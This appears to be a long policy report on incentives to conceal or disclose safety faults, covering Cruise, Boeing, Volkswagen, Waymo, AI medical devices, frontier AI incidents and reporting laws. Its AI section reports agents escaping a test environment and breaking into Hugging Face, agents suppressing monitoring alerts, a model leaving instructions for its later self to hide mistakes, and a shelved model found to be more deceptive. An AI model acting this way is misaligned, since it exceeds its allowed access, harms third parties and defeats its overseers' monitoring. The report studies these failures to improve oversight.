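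The fines were tiny compared with Cruise's losses. The utilities commission fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, a total of $112,500, which was the most the commission could impose, according to Claims Journal (2024). NHTSA's penalty was $1.5 million, and the criminal fine was $500,000. Cruise lost $3.48 billion in 2023, or about $9.5 million a day, according to *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024). At that rate, the three fines together equaled about five hours of losses.

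Losing permission to operate was far more serious. GM had planned for Cruise to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025, according to WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. In December 2024 it stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and cost of development and growing competition, so the crash was at most one of several causes.

When fines are this small, the earlier inequality becomes simpler. The main thing a company can lose by reporting is its permit, and the main thing it can lose by hiding the fault is the same permit. If we ignore the fines and any further harm from the fault, silence pays whenever

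r > d

Here r is the chance that the company loses its permit if it reports a fault, and d is the chance that the authority finds an unreported fault later and withdraws the permit. The value of the permit cancels out, so a company that sees a 30% chance of losing its permit if it reports and a 20% chance if it stays quiet will stay quiet, whether the permit is worth $1 million or $1 billion. An authority can change that by making companies less likely to lose their permits when they report faults, or by getting better at finding faults itself.

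### Boeing and the price of pilot training

In the Boeing case, too, a regulator did not hear about safety-critical software, but Boeing's employees were probably not trying to protect the plane's approval. The 737 MAX airliner had a system called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. MAX planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, attributes both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS.

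One group of FAA officials decided whether the 737 MAX was safe to fly. Another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of earlier 737s would need before flying it. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing accepted responsibility for the conduct of two of its technical pilots, who had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS through misleading statements, half-truths and omissions. Other Boeing employees had told the airworthiness officials that MCAS would operate in a wider range of conditions than originally planned.

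The FAA as a whole therefore had information that its training group lacked. JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy* (2021) reports the allegation that Boeing left essential details of MCAS out of aircraft manuals and training materials. The training group set its requirements without knowing how MCAS really worked, and airlines trained their pilots to those requirements.

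Money is the best-supported motive. Boeing estimated that it would have cost the company $243.6 million if the training group had required sessions in a full-flight simulator. NPR's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Over 737 Max Fraud* (2021) quotes David Burns, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, as saying that Boeing's employees "chose the path of profit over candor". That was the prosecutors' view, but Boeing agreed not to dispute the facts in the settlement.

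Fear of losing approval explains much less of the deception, because the officials who could have refused to certify the plane heard about the wider use of MCAS. The training group could make the 737 MAX more expensive to introduce, and that was reason enough to deceive it. Liability and reputation became much larger concerns after the first crash, and prosecutors alleged that the concealment continued while airlines were flying the plane, but those concerns can't explain why the deception began.

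A vendor of certified machine-learning software could face a similar temptation even if its certificate is safe. Suppose the certifier of the vehicle-recognition program would require a week of extra training for every operator if it learned of the snow problem. The vendor might hide the problem to keep down the cost of using the program. Or it could tell the engineers who test the software but not the office that writes the training rules.

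### How the Boeing prosecution ended

Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge if it met certain conditions for three years. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion:

- $1.77 billion to airlines that could not fly their grounded planes
- $500 million to the families and beneficiaries of people who died
- $243.6 million as a criminal penalty

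The penalty equaled the amount Boeing had expected to save on simulator training. Sentencing rules allowed up to twice that amount, but prosecutors chose the bottom of the range. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if the company is sure to be caught. With a 50% chance of discovery, Boeing's expected fine would have been $121.8 million, half of what it stood to save.

The full $2.5 billion was about ten times the saving, so a company that expected to pay that much if caught would do better to report the fault unless it thought the chance of discovery was below about 10%. But 90% of the money compensated airlines and families for the crashes, and someone who conceals a fault without expecting a crash will not expect to pay that part.

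In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. The case could then have gone to trial, but in May 2025 the two sides signed a new agreement under which the government would drop the charge. Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures, according to PBS News' *Boeing won't face criminal charge over 737 Max crashes that killed hundreds* (2025).

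Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025, although he agreed with the families that the deal did not secure "the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". According to FlightGlobal, he said he had no power to refuse the dismissal just because he disagreed with the government. The families appealed, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected their petitions in March 2026. It found that prosecutors had consulted the families as the law requires, and that it had no authority to review the merits of the dismissal.

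Boeing received no credit for coming forward, because it did not tell prosecutors about the deception in time. It received partial credit for cooperating, because it began only after the first six months of the investigation. Boeing made very large payments but was not criminally convicted. Other companies may conclude that they could survive concealing a fault, though few would want to spend five years in court as Boeing did.

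### Volkswagen's two kinds of driving

Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an official emissions test, using signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software let the pollution controls work fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where some cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

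Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring cars' exhaust on the road, and published their results in 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen gave regulators other explanations and carried out a recall that did not solve the problem. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency said the company admitted the truth only when regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

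Approval mattered more here than in the other two cases. Cars that exceeded the limits on the road could not honestly qualify for sale in the United States, so telling the truth would have meant losing the certificate. The company got into that position because better pollution controls would have made the cars more expensive or less pleasant to drive. Once millions of cars were on the road, it also had reason to keep quiet to avoid liability and protect its reputation.

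Volkswagen designed its software to behave as it did, so the case is a poor guide to how companies treat faults they find by accident. It is more useful as a warning about testing. A certifier's own tests of the vehicle-recognition program would reveal the snow problem only if the program behaved the same way in tests as in use. Regulators caught Volkswagen because somebody measured the cars outside the laboratory, and checking the program in ordinary use would work in the same way.

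### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has reported its own faults several times. In December 2023 two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Nobody was hurt. Waymo installed a fix on every car by 12 January 2024 and filed a recall covering 444 vehicles the following month.

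Waymo recalled 672 vehicles in June 2024, after one of its cars hit a utility pole in an alley, and 1,212 in May 2025 because its cars had run into gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 because of how they behaved around stopped school buses. NHTSA was already investigating before the last two recalls, so they are weaker evidence of candour than the first.

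Disclosure was bearable for Waymo partly because a software recall does not require anyone to bring a car to a garage. Every car already had the new software when the company filed the first recall, so the filing took none of them off the road. In the earlier fleet example, the vendor would avoid nearly all of its $6 million loss if it could fix the fault before reporting it and keep the copies in use.

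Waymo also had little to gain from silence. Robotaxi companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA whether or not they admit a software fault, and collisions on public streets have witnesses. US law requires companies to report a safety defect once they have identified one, so calling the recall "voluntary" means only that the regulator did not have to order it.

Cruise is a good comparison because it too filed a recall when the circumstances were easy. In March 2023 one of its cars hit the back of a San Francisco bus, without injuring anyone. Cruise changed the software within days and announced a recall of 300 vehicles in April. Six months later, a woman was badly injured in a crash involving one of its cars, and Cruise had no fix ready, hostile press coverage and a pending request to expand. This time it stayed silent, although it had the same chief executive, which suggests that circumstances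 mattered at least as much as corporate character.

Waymo's approach is a safety risk because a company that waits for a fix may leave a known fault on the road until the fix is ready. In the case of the towed pickup, that period lasted a month at most. Fixing a deeper flaw in a learned system could take much longer, and the authority would not have the chance to restrict the cars in the meantime.

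### Fault reports for AI medical devices

Medical device manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. Everhart and colleagues (BMJ, 2025) checked how well manufacturers met this deadline, using more than 4.4 million reports about devices of all kinds from September 2019 to December 2022. They compared the date each manufacturer learned of an event with the date the FDA received its report.

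| Timing of report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Dates missing or unusable | About 15% |

About one report in seven was late, and three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late ones. Poor record-keeping at a few companies could explain this concentration as easily as a general wish to hide faults. The study can't count events that nobody reported, and it does not separate AI devices from other devices.

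Also in 2025, Babic and colleagues published a study specifically of AI devices in npj Digital Medicine. They collected the FDA's reports of harm and malfunction for roughly 950 devices it authorised from 2010 to 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, so most devices had few or none. They concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective.

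A device may have no reports because it works well, because hardly anyone uses it, or because its mistakes are hard to recognise. If a program overlooks a tumour on a scan, the doctor may overlook it too, and months later everyone may attribute the miss to a difficult image. A doctor who spots the mistake will probably correct it without reporting it. The FDA's categories suit a broken pump better than a program that has become less accurate for one group of patients.

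Lee and colleagues (JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 authorised AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so manufacturers report some faults early, when withdrawal might be expected to hurt a new product most.

These studies do not measure motive. A report does not normally lead to a medical-device maker losing its authorisation, though the maker could still fear that it will. Lawsuits from patients, and lost sales if hospitals read the reports, seem more immediate worries. Some of the delays may be due to the cost of investigating each complaint rather than any wish to conceal faults.

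### Why exposed cases cannot give a rate

Cruise, Boeing and Volkswagen hid faults and Waymo did not, but this doesn't mean that three makers in four hide their faults. Recalls are public, so we can count almost all of them, whereas we can count only the concealments that were discovered.

Suppose companies in an industry openly report 60 serious faults in ten years, and investigators expose three more that companies had hidden. Any estimate of the share of faults that companies hid depends on how often hidden faults come to light.

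| Chance that a hidden fault comes to light | Faults hidden | Share of all known-to-the-maker faults that were hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 9% |
| 10% | 30 | 33% |
| 2% | 150 | 71% |

The public record could fit either a mostly honest industry or a mostly dishonest one. Nobody knows how likely a hidden fault in certified software is to be discovered, and the likelihood probably varies a great deal with the kind of fault.

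The exposed cases also had effects that outsiders could notice. Crashes drew attention to Cruise and Boeing, and outsiders could measure the pollution from Volkswagen's cars. A program that mislabels a few more trucks in snow may have no such visible effect. We therefore expect the known cases to involve more harm than the typical hidden anomaly, and perhaps stronger motives for concealment, because a company has more to lose from admitting a fault that has hurt someone.

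As part of its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them to add details about how its software had behaved. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries, and these smaller omissions would probably not have come out without the October crash. An authority could estimate how often reports omit such details by choosing reports at random from every company, including those with clean records, and comparing them with the cars' logs.

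## What AI companies disclose about their own models' failures

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly need no official approval to release one. They have no certificate to lose by admitting that a model misbehaved, so fear of decertification can't be the reason when they keep quiet. An admission can still hurt the company, which may have to delay a release. Plaintiffs can quote the admission in court, and customers may trust the product less. Rivals that say nothing about the same problem look safer.

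### Why a company may not want to go first

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues observed that developers seldom share cases of unexpected behaviour because a company that does so alone puts itself at a disadvantage. They urged developers to share more, including through joint channels. Sean McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021) presented a database of more than 1,000 incident reports, inspired by aviation's incident databases. The database used public reports, so it could not include failures that companies had kept to themselves.

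Suppose two companies have equally serious incidents that nobody else knows about. A company that publishes loses $6 million in sales and legal costs if its rival stays silent. It loses only $2 million if both publish, because neither looks worse. Each gains $3 million from the lessons in the other's reports.

| | Rival publishes | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Company publishes | Gains $1 million | Loses $6 million |
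| Company stays silent | Gains $3 million | $0 |

Without a penalty for silence, each company does better by staying silent whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both published. An expected penalty of more than $6 million would persuade a company to publish even if its rival stayed silent, and more than $2 million would be enough if the rival published. With a penalty of $3 million, each company would do what it expected the other to do, so they could end up either both publishing or both staying silent.

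In 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency, and recommended a system for reporting harmful events and clear protection for whistleblowers. The state passed a reporting law in September 2025.

### How the July 2026 incident became public

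In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped from a test environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day, according to *Deviant Machines*, a study of that year's AI incidents (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026).

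OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, it can't have been hiding the attack before then. But one of its teams had already noticed problematic behaviour by late May, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its weak response to early warnings contributed to what followed. Somebody may have withheld the warning, or nobody may have realised how serious it was.

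By the time OpenAI made the connection, the victim had published its own account and was investigating, so OpenAI probably could not have kept the matter quiet for long. It still deserves some credit for its quick admission, because Cruise also faced near-certain discovery and left out the worst fact.

After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic published an account of three incidents of its own on 30 July, and Meta disclosed unauthorised access by its agents. OpenAI's admission may have made disclosure less damaging for them, as in the example, where publishing costs $2 million instead of $6 million once a rival has gone first. They may also have expected outsiders to start looking for such incidents.

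Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief, and it published this correction even though it made the models look worse.

OpenAI also gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

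The inquiry was narrow, however. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that it covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. They could therefore explain a good deal about the agents' behaviour but not how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings in May, which would best show whether people had kept a problem quiet.

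METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What the reporting laws cover

OpenAI apparently had no duty to disclose the attack under SB 53, California's reporting law for developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models. At a hearing in August, an official from the state's emergency services office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

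| Law | Deadline for reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | "Without undue delay" | Duty in force since August 2025; European Commission able to enforce it since August 2026 |

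The EU duty covers serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains when comparing the three states.

The state laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident", so they share its gaps. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An incident without such harm counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

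- the model used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring
- this happened outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour
- it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Arnold and Llerena think the July incident arguably met the condition about evaluations, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and was not trying to provoke an attack on a real company. Public information at the time left unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to show, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They object that a company often can't know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and a report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

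California's legislators weakened the bill before it passed. According to a State Assembly analysis, they limited some categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A $1 million penalty would not change the choice of either company in the example. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

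Even a required report needs little more than a date and a brief summary. Another part of SB 53 may encourage companies to look for undiscovered incidents. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, which should reduce the harm to a company's reputation.

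But Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty tied to risk assessments can backfire if the law sets no minimum standard for them. A company could avoid awkward findings by doing a superficial assessment or none. It would then be like the missile operator who is better off not taking a test for sleep apnoea.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The request may reflect concern about safety, but it also serves OpenAI's interest, because a company that has already admitted its failures benefits if its rivals must admit theirs.

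### Failures nobody noticed and failures nobody published

A company may fail to publish an incident because it never noticed it. Lemieux and Abouzeid collect figures that suggest this happens often.

| Who was looking | What they covered or found | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitors, in the training runs behind two reported cases | 20% of samples | Anything that appeared only in the other 80% |
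| Anthropic's first scan of its test records | Three incidents | At least one more |
| Hugging Face's first automated scan after the attack | A quarter of the passwords and other secrets it later recovered | Three-quarters of them |
| Developers, before the research group Transluce published its findings | Agent activity from May 2026 onward | Activity in March, and possibly in November 2025 |

As the victim, Hugging Face had strong reason to find out what the attackers had taken, yet its first scan missed most of it. A poor first search is therefore weak evidence that a company wanted to hide something.

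Monitoring a fifth of the samples can work well for common behaviour. If OpenAI chose the samples at random and its monitor recognised every case, behaviour that appeared in ten samples would have an 89% chance of being detected at least once. Behaviour that appeared only once would have a 20% chance, so rare but serious behaviour could easily be missed. In one of the two cases, a model in training left instructions for its later self to conceal mistakes, and the monitor detected this only after six weeks.

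Fear of reporting problems can still affect whether they are detected, because people decide how much to monitor. Checking every sample takes money and computing power, so a company with nothing to hide might also stop at 20%. The coverage figures don't show whether a company limited its checks to save resources or because it preferred not to know about problems.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, about a third at most. This is the best public figure on incidents that OpenAI knew about but did not publish.

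There could be legitimate reasons for the difference. Some of the incidents may have been minor or still under review. OpenAI has said that reviewing its agents' logs will take months and that it has been notifying dozens of outside organisations. Publishing the details before those organisations fix their weaknesses could help other attackers. In September the company voluntarily published six more reports of concerning behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). It cautioned that its reports do not reflect how often such behaviour occurs.

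Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a company kept quiet about a failure or did not know about it. For example, Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Suppose a company detects half of its incidents and publishes a third of those, so the public learns of one in six. A law that made the company publish everything it detected would raise that share to half. Better monitoring that caught every incident would raise it to a third if the company still published only a third of what it detected. Outsiders who see only the published incidents can't tell which change would help more.

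Independent testing avoids some of these problems. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran 122 hacking tests on models from several developers and found unsanctioned actions in ten of the tests, or about 8%. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate does not apply to everyday use. But it counted the uneventful runs as well as those with unsanctioned actions, which companies' incident reports rarely do.

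### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

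OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports. The state has not yet proved its allegations in court.

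Bonta cited OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings gives plaintiffs evidence. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, while reporting remained voluntary, companies that offered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

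Silence might not have protected OpenAI, because part of the state's case concerns what the company allegedly withheld. The lawsuit is evidence that publishing research can create legal risk, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have hidden the attack.

The possible cost is also very hard to predict. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, along with court orders and the return of any profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it counted one per defendant for each of a million misled users. A company that can't tell which penalty it faces may prefer to say as little as possible.

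### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees may have their own reasons to keep quiet, even if their company benefits from openness. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts.

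OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of the violations. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to their letter, Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

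Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule while trying to help an outside evaluator. OpenAI also has a legitimate reason to control such information, since a company that can't trust its staff with secrets may give evaluators less access. The public evidence is too thin to show who is right.

The effect on colleagues depends more on what they believe than on who is right. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who knows only that somebody lost a job after talking to METR can't tell what is allowed, and the safest response is to tell evaluators less. Nuclear personnel face a similar uncertainty when their commander can decertify them for a loss of confidence. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty for its employees by explaining what kinds of communication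 its policies forbid, without revealing any secrets.

SB 53 offers limited help in a dispute like this. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. A conversation with a private evaluator such as METR would not obviously qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who could claim protection, and the Assembly's analysis notes that contractors lost it altogether.

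### The release that OpenAI shelved

Less than two weeks before the dismissals, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

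Someone at OpenAI ran the tests and reported an unwelcome result, and managers gave up a planned release because of it. No certifier had to suspend the model. This is good evidence that AI companies don't always hide findings that could cost them money.

Circumstances made the decision easier. OpenAI was already under investigation over the July attack, so releasing a model it knew to be deceptive would have been unusually risky. The delay also turned out to be short, because the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company with no replacement nearly ready would have lost more from a delay.

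One shelved model can't show how often companies act on bad results. If a company releases a model despite a failed test, it has little reason to announce the failure, so outsiders are more likely to hear about the cautious decisions. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A company worried about falling behind its rivals could speed up its releases by making the tests easier. Outsiders would then see fewer delays and might think the models had become safer.

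## Rules that make reporting cheaper than silence

An authority can encourage reporting by reducing what people lose when they report or increasing what they expect to lose if they stay silent. The US military and the aviation regulator, the FAA, have tried several ways to do this, and certifiers of machine-learning systems could borrow from them. The danger is that a lenient authority will keep an unfit person on duty or a faulty system in use.

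### Suspending people only for cause

The 2014 Department of Defense reviewers recommended that nuclear units suspend people only for an actual cause, not a possible one. Members who had seen a doctor would tell a supervisor or commander when they returned, and that person would deal with any problem. Members who failed to report back would face ordinary military discipline. For the airman with the painful knee, this would have removed most of the downside of reporting his scan. It would have helped the missile operator with the sedating pill much less, because a sedative is an actual cause for suspension.

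The Pentagon followed part of this advice. GAO found that the January 2015 manual dropped "temporary decertification", which commanders previously had to impose as soon as they received information that was, or appeared to be, a reason to decertify someone.

The Pentagon also changed the inspections that had encouraged needless suspensions. By 2017, inspectors came every 24 months instead of every 18 and relied more on interviews and hypothetical cases. Air Force inspectors looked at records only if the answers suggested staff did not know the procedures. The Navy still checked a sample of health records, which gave it some protection against commanders who had become too lax.

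There is very little evidence that reporting then rose. Air Force officials at one nuclear wing told GAO that people felt more comfortable disclosing their own problems or mistakes. But the officials were describing inspections, so they may have meant paperwork errors more than illness or drinking, and GAO gives no figures. Even a clear rise in reporting would have been hard to attribute to the new suspension rules, because the Air Force was changing much else at the time. In May 2014 its Global Strike Command said it would adopt 98% of more than 300 recommendations from a survey of its missile wings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFGSC Rolls Out Missileer Cure*.

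The Pentagon's routine statistics would probably not show such a rise. The annual report form in the Department of the Air Force's manual has spaces for the number of people certified, decertified and reinstated, and for the reasons for decertification, but not for the number of suspensions or of problems that members reported themselves. Adding those two figures would be an easy way to find out whether milder treatment works.

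The reforms also left members with a lot to report. *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014) quotes Zannis Pappas, the colonel in charge of missile careers, as saying, "Our rule of thumb is, when in doubt, report it." He gave a pending divorce as an example. Members can follow that advice comfortably only if they believe doubtful cases rarely lead to suspension.

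### Confidential care

Confidentiality makes seeing a doctor less risky, so it could help people who avoid getting a diagnosis. *Outpatient Mental Health Treatment Utilization and Military Career Impact* explains that when Marines voluntarily make a mental-health appointment, the provider's default is "no contact" with their commander. The provider need not contact the commander unless there is an imminent risk, a serious concern about fitness for duty or a threat to the mission. Nuclear personnel have less privacy. Nieberg (2024), in *Troops are skipping mental health treatment over privacy fears, report finds*, lists work with nuclear weapons among nine circumstances in which military providers must disclose health information.

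The Army began a pilot of confidential alcohol treatment in 2009, and soldiers used it when it was available. *Alcohol Use and Operational Readiness in the U.S. Active-duty Military*, a review of research, reports that the Army never expanded the pilot, for unknown reasons. In 2023 the Pentagon let personnel who met certain criteria refer themselves for care without their commander knowing. The review found little or no systematic research on whether such policies work.

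A privacy rule has little effect if people don't know about it. In the RAND research that Nieberg describes, about 56% of respondents wrongly thought that providers had to notify a commander when someone missed a mental-health appointment. Almost 90% said they would limit what they told a military provider because of privacy concerns.

RAND suggested telling commanders only about a patient's duty limitations. The nuclear programme already does something similar for sexual-assault victims who make a restricted report. If it extended this to insomnia, a doctor could tell the commander that an operator should stand no alerts for a month, without mentioning sleeping pills. The operator would come off duty just as quickly but would have less to fear from the commander's prejudices.

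The main objection is that commanders are supposed to judge the whole person. A commander who knew about an operator's debts and drinking, but not his depression, might underestimate the danger. Even with privacy, colleagues still have to work the extra shifts, and they may guess the reason anyway.

### Waiving penalties for honest mistakes

Aviation has a long-running scheme that rewards people for reporting. Pilots, mechanics, flight attendants and others can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to the space agency NASA. If the FAA later learns of a violation from another source, a person who reported it to NASA can escape a fine or the suspension of a certificate. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) lists the conditions:

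- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still make a formal finding that the person broke a rule. Air traffic controllers come under a separate programme.

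Suppose a pilot accidentally descends below her assigned altitude. If a controller noticed, a report to NASA could save her from a suspension. If nobody noticed, the report takes a little of her time, and the FAA will not learn her name from it. She is therefore better off reporting in either case and doesn't need to estimate her chance of being caught. The 10-day limit encourages her to report promptly, but if she waits until the eleventh day, she loses the waiver and most of her reason to report.

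*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) gives the best evidence that immunity encourages reporting. The FAA ran an earlier scheme for reporting near misses from 1968 to 1971. It withdrew immunity after about a year, the number of reports fell sharply, and the agency abandoned the scheme. The designers of NASA's later system expected about 2,000 reports a year and received more than 5,000. Much of this evidence comes from congressional witnesses who wanted to keep the immunity waiver, and the accounts don't rule out other reasons for the changes.

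The waiver also limited enforcement. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, told Congress that it had blocked 116 actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. That would mean the FAA lost about a quarter of its cases. Bond complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation.

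His critics thought he exaggerated. Congressman John Burton calculated that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed. In a separate sample of 175 cases with a report on file, 21 involved deliberate acts or other conduct the waiver did not cover, and FAA staff had apparently dropped them by mistake.

At first, one person's report protected everybody involved in an incident. A compromise in 1979 limited this protection to people who reported the incident themselves and had no earlier violation on record. This weakened the incentive to report but made it harder for repeat offenders to use the scheme to avoid punishment.

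The waiver is a poor model for handling reports of illness, because it excludes cases that reveal a lack of qualification or competence. A pilot who reports blackouts may be unfit to fly, unlike most pilots who report a wrong turn. In the nuclear programme, a similar waiver might excuse a guard who forgot to report a prescription on time, while still letting the commander suspend him if the medicine was dangerous.

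### Reports to someone who cannot punish

The FAA's first version of the scheme, in 1975, already promised a waiver, but pilots' and controllers' organisations did not trust the agency, and most opposed the scheme. The FAA then brought in NASA as an "honest broker". According to Eisenbraun, the number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. Since the waiver was not new, sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA may explain much of the increase, although the organisations also began urging their members to take part.

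NASA's procedures make its promise believable. NASA time-stamps the part of the form with the person's name, sends it back as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. It then removes other identifying details, but leaves the names in when it passes on reports of crimes and accidents. It also bars its analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

Anonymous reports can still lead to fixes. Eisenbraun describes a pilot near Las Vegas whom controllers had cleared to descend to 3,500 feet on a moonless night, although the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second about the same problem. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure without needing to know who the pilots were.

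An independent recipient of reports could help even more with certified software. In the earlier fleet example, the vendor could hide the snow problem without risk only while it controlled the units' reports.

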